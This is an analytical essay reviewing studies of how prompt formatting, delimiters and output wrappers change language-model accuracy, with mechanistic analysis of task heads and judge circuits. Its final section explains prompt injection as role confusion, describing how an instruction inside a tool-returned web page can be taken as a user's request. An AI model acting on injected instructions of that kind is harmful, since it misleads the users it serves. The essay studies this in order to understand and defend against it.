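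In one task, the model had to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Accuracy was 4.3 per cent with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 per cent without the colons. Random guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels, perhaps towards one category that was rarely right, rather than merely leaving it without the information it needed. Cho and colleagues found that removing the colons from film-review prompts slightly lowered accuracy, so removing colons does not always help.

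It is hard to predict which formats will do well. In LLaMA-2-7B, separators and numbering styles had the most consistent effects. Capitalization could matter a lot in one format, but it had almost no consistent effect across formats. When the researchers changed one feature of a format and then another, both changes moved accuracy in the same direction about a third of the time, which is what a random ordering of the three formats would produce.

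Good formats also transferred poorly between models. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also won on LLaMA-2-13B only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If some marks were generally better retrieval cues, we would expect closely related models to agree more often. Any advantage a mark has seems to depend on the model and the rest of the prompt.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each takes 320,000 evaluations per task. Sclar and colleagues reduced this to 40,000 with Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. In each round, the method draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest value on a few new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats get most of the questions, but uncertain ones still get some. The first half of the evaluations is used to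 find the best format, and the second half to find the worst, by testing the format with the lowest value in each round.

With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 6.4 and 56.2. The researchers had to score the two models by different methods, so the lower figures may not mean that GPT-3.5 is less sensitive. The medians are also not comparable with the 7.5 points above, which came from only ten formats.

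### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

Developers often choose between whole document formats rather than between single separators. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) put the same instructions and examples into plain text, Markdown, and the data-exchange formats JSON and YAML. They tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. The table gives the best and worst scores for three of the models on three of the tests. In HumanEval, the model writes short programs, and in the last test it translates code from one programming language to another.

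| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 32k | GPT-4 1106 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.7 JSON, 50.0 Markdown | 81.3 Markdown, 77.8 JSON | 81.2 Markdown, 73.9 JSON |
| HumanEval | 59.8 JSON, 40.2 plain text | 76.2 plain text, 22.0 JSON | 86.6 Markdown, 82.9 plain text |
| Java to C# | 78.4 JSON, 66.5 plain text | 74.2 Markdown, 67.2 plain text | 77.0 Markdown, 68.2 plain text |

He et al. conclude that larger models are less affected by format. That holds for MMLU, but a GPT-4 model had the largest gap in the study, losing 54 points on HumanEval with JSON. The drop may have occurred because JSON writes line breaks inside a string as backslash codes, which makes program code look different. Or the model may have replied in JSON, which the test software couldn't run. The newer GPT-4 model had no such drop.

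They also found that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to Markdown and JSON prompts on only 16 per cent of MMLU questions. This is surprisingly low, because with accuracies of 50 and 60 per cent, both formats would lead to the right answer on about 30 per cent of questions even if their successes were independent. The comparison probably counted the same answer in different words as two responses.

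No format was best for every model. GPT-3.5 generally did best with JSON and GPT-4 with Markdown. On one test, the two GPT-3.5 versions shared over 70 per cent of their top formats, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often shared less than 20 per cent.

### Prompts that ask for a different form of answer

Mehta tested five "wrappers", or templates for the same question, each requiring a different form of answer: only the final answer, a JSON object, labelled fields with tags around them, labelled fields without tags, or some reasoning before the answer. Four models each answered 200 questions from each of seven tests, five times with every wrapper, for a total of 140,000 answers. The Format Sensitivity Index is the spread across the five wrappers for one model on one test.

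A program then extracted each answer, and Mehta marked an output wrong if the program couldn't read it. *Parseability* is the share of outputs the program could read. The table gives the range, in percentage points, of accuracy and of parseability across the wrappers, averaged over the seven tests.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
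| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The largest model was by far the least sensitive, but size does not explain the order of the others, since the smallest, Mistral-7B, was the second least sensitive. Qwen's 2.4 points is small enough that random variation between runs may account for much of it.

These figures do not measure format sensitivity in the narrow sense, because the wrappers change what the model has to write as well as how the question looks. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, which could cut off the final answer when the wrapper asks for reasoning. He padded the prompts with whitespace to make them similar in length, which is itself a change of format. The average index was about the same in cases where prompt lengths differed by at most 5 per cent, so length is unlikely to explain the result.

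### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A model might answer "B" in one format and "It's Canberra" in another, and a program that looks only for a letter would count the second as wrong.

They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six benchmarks, and scored most of the answers in two ways. One used the customary automatic rules. In the other, a second language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the automatic rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that range can't have such a small standard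 deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

The ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On maths problems, automatic rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Mehta's results fit the objection well. Phi-4 put 85.3 per cent of its JSON answers inside a Markdown code block, although the prompt forbade Markdown. The program could read only 2.8 per cent of the answers, and accuracy was 0.7 per cent. A person could probably have easily found the answers inside the code blocks.

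Across all combinations of model, test and wrapper, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. Mehta also fitted a regression that allowed for differences between models, tests and wrappers, and a rise of 10 points in parseability still went with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. But some of this relationship is built into the definition of accuracy. Because unreadable answers count as wrong,

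$$\text{accuracy} = \text{parseability} \times \text{accuracy among readable answers}.$$

The regression would give about the same result if wrappers changed only whether the program could read an answer and models got 82 per cent of the readable answers right. So it supports the view that most of this effect comes from unreadable output, but doesn't show that wrappers leave the model's knowledge or reasoning unchanged. Mehta notes that some wrappers raised accuracy even when the program could already read most answers.

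The objection is weaker against Sclar and colleagues' main results, because no program had to read a written answer. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the valid answers, and counted the model as right if the correct answer was the most probable. When they instead required the output to begin with the exact answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, and accuracy closely followed the share of outputs that were valid answers. So rigid matching inflates the spread, but unreadable output cannot explain the 7.5 points they found by comparing probabilities.

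Hua and colleagues consider comparing probabilities unreliable too, and their extreme result for Gemma came from that method. Gemma's worst score, 25 per cent, is what guessing among four options would give. A chat model that is about to write "The correct answer is" may give every option letter a tiny probability as the next token. The order of those probabilities is then a poor guide to the answer it would go on to write.

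The scoring method can even reverse which format scores higher. In the stereotype task, removing the colons raised the score from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent when scoring compared probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2 to 33.2 per cent when scoring used exact matching. Sclar and colleagues do not state whether both pairs of scores come from the same model.

Comparing probabilities tests the model's immediate prediction at the end of the prompt, which is also what most experiments on retrieval examine. A judge assesses the answer the model eventually writes, which matters more to users. A change of format could alter the immediate prediction a great deal and the written answer hardly at all, especially if the model writes out some reasoning before answering.

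Even when a judge grades the answers, accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Human annotators in Hua and colleagues' study checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the model was right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 52 per cent. The templates therefore changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Random sampling can't explain the changes, because the models always chose the most probable token. But the templates also differed in wording, so layout caused only some of the changes, and perhaps not many.

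*The Format Tax* (2026) asks models to answer in JSON, XML or Markdown. It also controls for unreadable output, but does so by counting a correct answer as correct even if the format is invalid. Compared with free-form answers, accuracy still fell by more than 16 points in some conditions and rose by more than 12 in others. As with Mehta's wrappers, these changes come from asking for a different form of output.

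An unreadable answer is still a failure if another program has to use it, and recent models differ in how often they produce one. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero more often than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks that demanded exact formatting. This result concerns the models' ability to produce a format, not their sensitivity to one, because the layout of the prompt did not vary.

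### Many instructions and long texts

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models, all current in mid-2026. He wrote the same content as Markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and varied the number of instructions and the length of the text. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

In the first experiment, the models had to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94 per cent of its essays with 10 rules, in 24 per cent with 40, and in none with 80. The other models' rates also fell to zero or nearly zero by 80 rules in every format.

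The share of essays that satisfy every rule can't show much about the effect of format when there are many rules. A model that follows each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in under 2 per cent of its essays. The share of individual rules followed is more informative. It never differed by more than about 5 percentage points between Markdown and plain text, and which format did better varied between models. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message often had a larger effect, changing the share by up to 8.7 points with 160 rules.

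Format affected Gemini 3.5 Flash much more than the other models, which stayed within 2.5 points of their plain-text results. With 40 rules, Gemini's compliance was 18.1 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were plain text. With 80 rules, it was 10.7 points lower with prose and 15.0 points lower with a table. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private check of the rules.

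The second experiment is closer to a test of retrieval. Eliav generated facts about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know them from training. He put up to about 512,000 tokens of these facts into the prompt and asked for single names and numbers that a model could hardly guess, such as the name of a system's star.

Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model got between 98 and 100 per cent right in every format. Differences appeared only in longer texts. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the clearest cases, each based on 60 responses. The lengths are nominal, because the same facts take fewer tokens in some formats than in others.

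| Model and length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128k | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256k | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512k | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256k | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512k | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 |

The comparison between Markdown and plain text is the most relevant to structural markers. Both versions had the same words and line breaks, but the plain text lacked the symbols for headings, bullets and bold type. Haiku's accuracy was more than twice as high with these symbols, although they made the text about 26 per cent longer. We would expect this if the symbols helped the model find the right entry among thousands of similar ones. But at the greatest length, Sonnet 5 scored 20 points lower with the symbols. Plain text may have helped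 it there by being shorter, at about 374,000 tokens compared with 471,000 for Markdown.

Sonnet's difference is also less certain than Haiku's. The 60 responses come from only 20 questions, each asked three times, so four questions could produce the whole gap of 20 points. In about three quarters of its wrong answers in Markdown at that length, Sonnet replied that it had insufficient information, so the format may have affected whether it attempted an answer as well as its ability to find the fact.

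Eliav had planned to test whether any clear structure helps or only a table does. The paper gives two versions of the first hypothesis. One counts plain text as structured and prose as unstructured, and the other does the reverse. None of these hypotheses fits the results. A table was never the best format outright, and prose was best or tied for best in two of the five cases. Plain text was the worst format in three cases and best or tied for best in the other two. The paper's discussion says that plain text tied for best in three more cases, but the scores do not support this.

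The best format for Gemini seems to change between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but Eliav used different questions at the two lengths. With a fixed set of questions, Gemini's results with Markdown were close to perfect at both lengths, so the difference in questions probably explains part of the apparent reversal.

### Other tests of recent models

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, compared format changes with six other kinds of prompt change, including paraphrase, spelling errors and irrelevant sentences. The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini on 100 school maths problems. The format changes left every word and number in place. The stronger models handled changes of format, paraphrase and spelling well, but all four failed when the prompt contained conflicting instructions.

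Scoring is unlikely to be a problem in this study, since the answers are numbers and a program checks them to within 0.1 per cent. But Golsefid counts a model as failing only when its accuracy falls below 80 per cent of its starting level. A model that starts at 95 per cent could lose 18 points and still not count as failing, so the format may still have affected models that appear to cope well.

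*Brittlebench* (2026), which covers both frontier and open models, reports that prompt changes still alter results across model sizes and reasoning settings, and can change which model ranks higher. The changes preserve meaning but are not limited to layout, so the overall result does not isolate the effect of format. Sclar and colleagues found their largest spreads with few-shot prompts on LLaMA-2, so those figures are a poor guide to these newer models. On short texts, Eliav found that format made almost no difference to any model's ability to recall a fact.

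## What happens inside the model when the format changes

Changing a prompt's format can alter a model's answer at several stages of processing. Suppose a prompt shows a few labelled film reviews followed by a new one, and a different separator changes the model's answer from "positive" to "negative". The attention heads may have missed the words or examples they needed. The model may have retrieved that content but processed the prompt as a list of reviews to continue rather than as a classification task. Or it may have represented the review's sentiment correctly but converted it into the wrong word. All three failures lower accuracy, so distinguishing them requires a well-chosen task or an intervention inside the model.

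### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the delimiter between the solved examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols on four open chat models and GPT-4o, all from 2024. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Average of 30 |
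|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 (ampersand) | 52.0 (line break) | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 (dollar sign) | 65.0 (exclamation mark) | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 (question mark) | 60.2 (exclamation mark) | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 (closing bracket) | 80.2 (exclamation mark) | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 (question mark) | 78.6 (at sign) | 69.3 |

The differences are too large to be chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so random variation would give a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, but the open models' scores had standard deviations of 3.7 to 6.0. A few delimiters produced the extremes. Llama-3.1-8B scored much higher with the line break and the exclamation mark than with the other 28 delimiters, which gave scores between 33.7 and 43.7.

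GPT-4o's figures are less reliable because its interface did not provide the probabilities that Su and colleagues used to score the other models. They had to extract answers from its written replies, and they wrote their own extraction rule after the standard one failed. GPT-4o scored between 65.1 and 78.6 per cent with 27 of the 30 delimiters, and lower with the question mark, the colon and the exclamation mark. The scoring objection applies to those lower scores too, since the new rule may have misread some of the replies.

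Accuracy varied much less on ARC-Challenge. The spread was 1.8 points for Qwen, 2.6 for the large Llama model and 5.8 for the small one. Gemma's was 10.5, or 2.6 excluding its best delimiter, the line break. On CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions with five options each, the spread was 5.1 points for Qwen and 40.0 for the large Llama model. One possible reason for ARC's stability is that the lm-eval software normally scores it by the probability of each answer's full text, while MMLU and CommonsenseQA require an option letter. If a delimiter makes a model less likely to produce a letter, the model could still give the right text the highest probability.

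The delimiter also changed which model came out ahead. When the three small models all used the same delimiter, Qwen led for 25 delimiters, Gemma for five, and Llama-3.1-8B for none. Su and colleagues claim that the choice of delimiter can put any model in the lead, but this is true only if each model can use a different one.

The question mark was the worst delimiter for Gemma and GPT-4o on MMLU, and for three of the four open models on CommonsenseQA. In these experiments, the delimiter came directly between one example's answer and the next question, as in "Answer:B?Which". A question mark there might suggest doubt about the answer. It could also change how the tokeniser splits the characters on either side. Cho and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a colon with a word with its own meaning.

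### Whether the model found the right key

MMLU is a poor test of whether delimiters help a model find content, because the solved examples don't contain the answer to the final question. Su and colleagues therefore also used a lookup task, in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model must return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 per cent, depending on the delimiter.

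To explain this, they compared a line break with a space. Attention scores for the right key, relative to the other keys, were 25 per cent higher with the line break, and the difference was statistically significant. They conclude that a good delimiter directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

However, the researchers calculated these scores by feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. The scores therefore measure influence, not attention weights, and a token can influence the output without receiving attention from the end of the prompt. For example, if the list contains "cat: 7", an induction head could attend to "7" alone, but removing "cat" would still change the answer because the head finds "7" by what comes before it.

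We would also expect this result whenever the model answers correctly. If the model returns the value for "cat", removing "cat" should affect its output more than removing any other key. If it fails because it hasn't recognised that this is a lookup task, none of the keys may matter much. So the higher score could mean that the line break helped the model find the key, or that it helped the model recognise the task. A better test would be to copy the attention heads' keys and values from the line-break prompt into the prompt with spaces.

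Su and colleagues also used Banking77, a task that asks a model to sort bank customers' questions by purpose. They replaced the meaningful labels with names such as "class_00", so the model could learn what each label meant only from the examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied between 20 and 80 per cent depending on whether the delimiter was a space or a line break. As in the lookup task, the model may have failed to match the new question with the right example, or to recognise where one example ended and the next began.

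### Naming the delimiter

Su and colleagues also tested a remedy, adding a line that said which character separated the examples. Average accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. They left out Gemma, which has no system prompt. Their table of averages has mislabelled rows for MMLU, so the gains must be calculated from the accuracies. The table below also gives the spread, calculated from the scores for each delimiter.

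| Benchmark | Model | Average: before, after | Spread: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8, 42.7 | 18.3, 17.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7, 63.9 | 25.0, 15.7 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-70B | 73.7, 76.5 | 16.1, 16.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9, 57.8 | 29.1, 46.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7, 83.1 | 5.1, 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 52.2, 77.8 | 40.0, 17.9 |
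| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2, 49.2 | 5.8, 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1, 51.5 | 1.8, 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.7, 70.2 | 2.6, 1.7 |

The remedy raised accuracy more reliably than it reduced sensitivity, since the spread grew in four of the nine cases. Su and colleagues describe the remedy as a consistent improvement in robustness, but this is true only of the averages.

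The added line also described the task. On CommonsenseQA, it introduced the prompt as multiple-choice questions with answers, and the prompts apparently had no such introduction before. The two Llama models gained 26 and 28 points there, but only about 3 on MMLU, where the prompts already had an introductory line. This suggests that much of the gain on CommonsenseQA came from describing the task rather than naming the delimiter. Qwen's 14-point gain on MMLU is better evidence that naming the delimiter can help. Testing a line that described the task without mentioning the delimiter would have separated the two effects.

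### Fine-tuning on varied delimiters

Their other remedy was to train a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on conversations in which random characters replaced the usual line break in the chat template. They report that this did not help. Compared with ordinary training on the same conversations, it lowered MMLU scores by about 2 points and raised ARC-Challenge scores by about 3. They suspect it failed because the conversations contained no solved examples, so the model never practised separating them.

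But after ordinary training, the model had little sensitivity to remove. Its MMLU scores ranged from 57.0 to 58.1 per cent across the 30 delimiters, a spread of about 1 point, compared with about 2 points after training with varied delimiters. The paper gives no scores from before training, so we can't tell whether ordinary training reduced the sensitivity or the model had little to begin with.

The trained 3B model scored higher on MMLU with its worst delimiter than Llama-3.1-8B did with its best. On CommonsenseQA, the 3B model scored at least 72.9 per cent, while the 8B model never exceeded 51.4 per cent without the added line. The 8B model belongs to the same family and is more than twice the size, so it is unlikely to contain so much less of the relevant knowledge. Its low scores probably came from failing to recognise the prompt as a request for an option letter, or from failing to turn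 its knowledge into one.

### Heads that name the task

If a model fails to recognise a task, its internal representation of that task should be weak. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for task representations in 13 models, though most of their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared prompts that describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:".

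Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last hidden state into scores for possible next tokens and applies it to the output of a single attention head. Some heads gave their highest scores to words like "cities" in the capital-city task, and to "opposite" and "reverse" in a task that asked for opposites. The researchers call these *lexical task heads*, because their output names the task. Other heads, which they call *retrieval heads*, give their highest scores to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

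A head counted as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if, on at least 10 per cent of the prompts, one of its ten highest-scoring tokens came from a list of words describing the task. This criterion is loose, and in "The capital city of Japan is", a head could meet it simply by copying "city" from the prompt. That can't happen with the example prompts, because they never name the task. Across 17 simple tasks, the two styles of prompt shared 73 per cent of their lexical task heads on average, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly.

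To test whether the heads do the same job in both styles, the researchers averaged their outputs over many prompts, which removes the answer to any particular question. They then scaled up these averages and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task.

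Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and those heads had larger outputs on average. In 14 of the 17 tasks, adding examples to the prompt increased both accuracy and the number or strength of these heads. This correlation is weak evidence on its own that the heads improve accuracy, because extra examples might improve accuracy in some other way and strengthen the heads as a side effect.

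On prompts that the model had answered wrongly, replacing the outputs of the lexical task heads with amplified averages from successful prompts corrected some of the answers. More of the retrieval heads also favoured the right answer after the change. A stronger task signal can therefore improve retrieval, but amplification may also push a head beyond its usual range. In prompts that asked for JavaScript code, moderately amplifying the "Python" heads made the model write Python 90 per cent of the time, and amplifying them further made it repeat the word "Python".

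A prompt can also suggest the wrong task. In one case, the model had to name each product's maker, given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with this kind of ambiguity tended to activate the heads for naming a maker less and those for naming a country more.

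A delimiter might have a similar effect if it made the pairs in a prompt harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues varied the wording and the examples but never changed the delimiters alone. Applying their method to Su and colleagues' prompts could show whether the task heads are weaker with a question mark than with a line break.

### When a judge contradicts itself

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the grade can depend on whether they ask for a number or a yes-or-no answer. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, because 3 is the middle of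 the scale, but the descriptions match and both answers understate their similarity.

The researchers suspected that the model forms one judgment and then converts it into each kind of answer separately. They studied five open models on five tasks: judging grammar, logical entailment, similarity of meaning, the helpfulness of a response, and the tone of a review. For the rating prompts, they measured the model's *expected rating*,

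$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability of the rating $r$. A model that gives 3 a probability of 0.6 and 4 a probability of 0.4 has an expected rating of 3.4, even though it would print 3.

The researchers ran each model on pairs of texts that deserved opposite ratings and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference in rating. For each connection, they multiplied the change in the sending component's output by the sensitivity of the expected rating to the receiving component's input. The connections with the largest effects form a *circuit*. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, setting at most 200 connections in a run on one text to their values for the other text reproduced nearly all of the difference in rating.

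The researchers traced a second circuit for the version of each task that asked for a category. They called the connections found in both circuits the *latent evaluator* and those found in only one the *task formatters*. For grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit, and five only to the yes-or-no circuit. The latent evaluator was mainly in the middle and later layers.

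Two circuits that process the same sentence would overlap even without a shared stage of judgment, because both have to read the sentence. Feldhus and colleagues therefore switched off the whole evaluator and tested the models' general knowledge. In four of the five models, this nearly always did less damage than switching off an equal number of random parts of the same kind, but the damage could still be large. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78 to 48 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 20 per cent. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator did more damage than random removal, lowering the score on the same questions from 79 to 18 per cent.

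### Transferring a judgment between formats

The main test moved the judgment from one format to the other. The researchers recorded the evaluator's activity when a model gave a text a high rating. They then inserted this activity into a run on a poor text for which the model would not normally choose the positive label, such as "Yes". The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model switched to that label.

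| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Review tone | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Helpfulness | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer worked almost every time on four of the five tasks, which is strong evidence that a model can use the same internal judgment in both formats. In the other four models, it worked less than half the time in 16 of the 19 results.

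Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the task formatters. The entailment task has three possible labels, and in Gemma-3-27B the late layers spread probability over all three, so a transferred judgment might not make any one label the most likely. This can't fully explain the failures, because the transfer also mostly failed on review tone, which has only two labels. The researchers suggest that the formatters of larger models accept fewer judgments from another format. But they acknowledge that the evaluator's activity might depend on the format, which would also make a transfer fail.

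They argue against that possibility with a steering experiment. They subtracted the evaluator's activity for poor texts from its activity for good ones and added the difference to runs on another task. Adding the difference from the grammar task raised Qwen2.5-7B's expected rating on entailment from 2.75 to 4.94, so the model seems to represent "good" similarly for quite different subjects. However, both tasks required a rating.

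Steering from one format to another did not work. On the similarity task, a direction taken from yes-or-no prompts should have raised the ratings, but it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 2.86 to 2.08 and Gemma-3-12B's from 3.40 to 2.74. It left two models almost unchanged and raised Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.43. The researchers take this as further evidence that separate formatters handle the two kinds of answer. We would also expect this result if the models represented the judgment differently in each format, in which case there would be no single stable judgment to convert.

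Another result supports bad conversion more directly, at least for some models. On the similarity task, Llama-3.1-8B's printed ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. A probe trained on human ratings reached 0.89 from the model's hidden states, and a single direction inside the model reached 0.82 without any human labels. So the model had better information about similarity than it printed. Part of the gap may come from rounding, because a rating from 1 to 5 can't express small differences, and using the expected rating instead raised the correlation to 0.77. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, the printed rating did about as well as the internal direction, at 0.85 and 0.84.

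These experiments changed the kind of answer the model had to give, which is a larger change than a new separator. In a side test closer to a layout change, the researchers reworded the instructions and traced the circuits again. The new circuits overlapped with the old ones about as much as circuits traced from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap noticeably, so the labels seem to affect which connections the model uses, although less overlap does not necessarily mean a different verdict.

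### Telling the explanations apart

When a change of delimiter causes errors on MMLU, the model is more likely to be failing to recognise the task or convert the answer than missing a fact it needs, because the final question is complete and the model's knowledge comes from training. In the lookup and Banking77 tasks, the answer depends on earlier parts of the prompt, so missing content remains a plausible explanation.

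The probabilities of the option letters could help separate the two explanations for MMLU. If the four letters together have a very low probability, the model was likely to write something else and probably hadn't identified what kind of answer to give. If they have nearly all the probability but a wrong letter ranks first, the model had identified the form of the answer, and the error came from its judgment or from the conversion. Su and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

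A causal test would start with a question written in two formats, only one of which leads the model to the right answer. Researchers would then copy parts of the successful run into the failing one and see which parts restore the right answer.

| Explanation | What should restore the answer | What the failing run should already contain |
|---|---|---|
| Content not found | Keys and values at the relevant content and nearby markers | A task signal of normal strength |
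| Task not recognised | Outputs of the heads that name the task | The relevant content, at its usual tokens |
| Judgment converted badly | Late components specific to the kind of answer | The same judgment as in the successful run |

The last column matters because a fault at one stage can look like a fault at another. Yang and colleagues found that retrieval heads work better when the task signal is stronger, so a failure to retrieve a fact may begin with a failure to recognise the task. Conversely, amplifying the task heads might make up for weak retrieval cues, and researchers could then wrongly conclude that the task signal had been the problem. Copying activity at its natural strength, rather than amplifying it, would reduce this risk.

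None of the three studies ran this test on a change of layout alone. Su and colleagues changed only the delimiter but did not intervene on the model's internal activity. The other two studies intervened, but on prompts that differed in wording, examples or the kind of answer required.

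## Role tags: how a model tells who is speaking

The role tags in a chat template identify the source of each stretch of text, whereas a separator between two solved examples marks, at most, the boundary between them. If "Delete the old files" comes from the user, the model should treat it as a request. If the same sentence is on a web page that a search tool returned, it is only part of the page's content. In the model's own reasoning, it appears to be a decision the model has already made. Changing only the role tag can therefore change how the model should respond to a sentence.

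### A conversation as the model receives it

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reproduces a conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, how to grow tomatoes. Every message opens with the same special token. In the user's message, this token is followed by the word "user", a special token that marks the beginning of the text, the question, and a special token that closes the message.

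The model's reply consists of two messages. In both, the opening token is followed by the word "assistant", another special token and a channel name, which is "analysis" for the model's private reasoning and "final" for the answer that the user sees. When the user asks a second question, about growing tomatoes in Austin, the message begins with "user" again. The software then adds the opening of an assistant message, and the model continues from there.

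A model receives a conversation, including its role tags, as one sequence of tokens. The tags appear only at the edges of each message, so a word in the middle of a long message has no label of its own. Its hidden state can include the speaker's role only if attention carries the role from the tag or the model infers it from the surrounding words.

Templates also differ in which roles they have. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, compared the templates of several open models and found that Gemma 3's has only user and model roles. The template turns a system message into a user message and drops a tool's result, so the model never receives it.

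### How training gives the tags their meaning

A model trained only to continue text might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", as though continuing a worksheet. Early users avoided this by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the likely continuation. Developers later replaced these labels with formal tags that software inserts, and trained models on conversations in that format.

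During this training, developers usually count prediction errors only on the assistant's text. The user's messages still serve as context, but the model isn't trained to produce them. Ye and colleagues argue that roles exist to keep competing aims apart in this way. For example, reasoning must allow for dead ends, while an answer should be short and clear, so rewarding both in the same message would conflict. Developers also use the tags to rank messages by authority, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output.

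In ordinary conversations, writing style is also a clue to the role. The gpt-oss reasoning about tomatoes contains clipped notes such as "Must keep it a few sentences", while the user writes in full questions. Tag and style nearly always agree in training, so a model can predict the text well by relying on either.

### Reading roles from hidden states

To find out which clue matters more, Ye and colleagues trained probes to recognise the effect of the tags alone. They took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and made five versions of each by putting it inside the tags for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. Each passage's words were the same in all five versions, so a probe could not use them to tell the roles apart.

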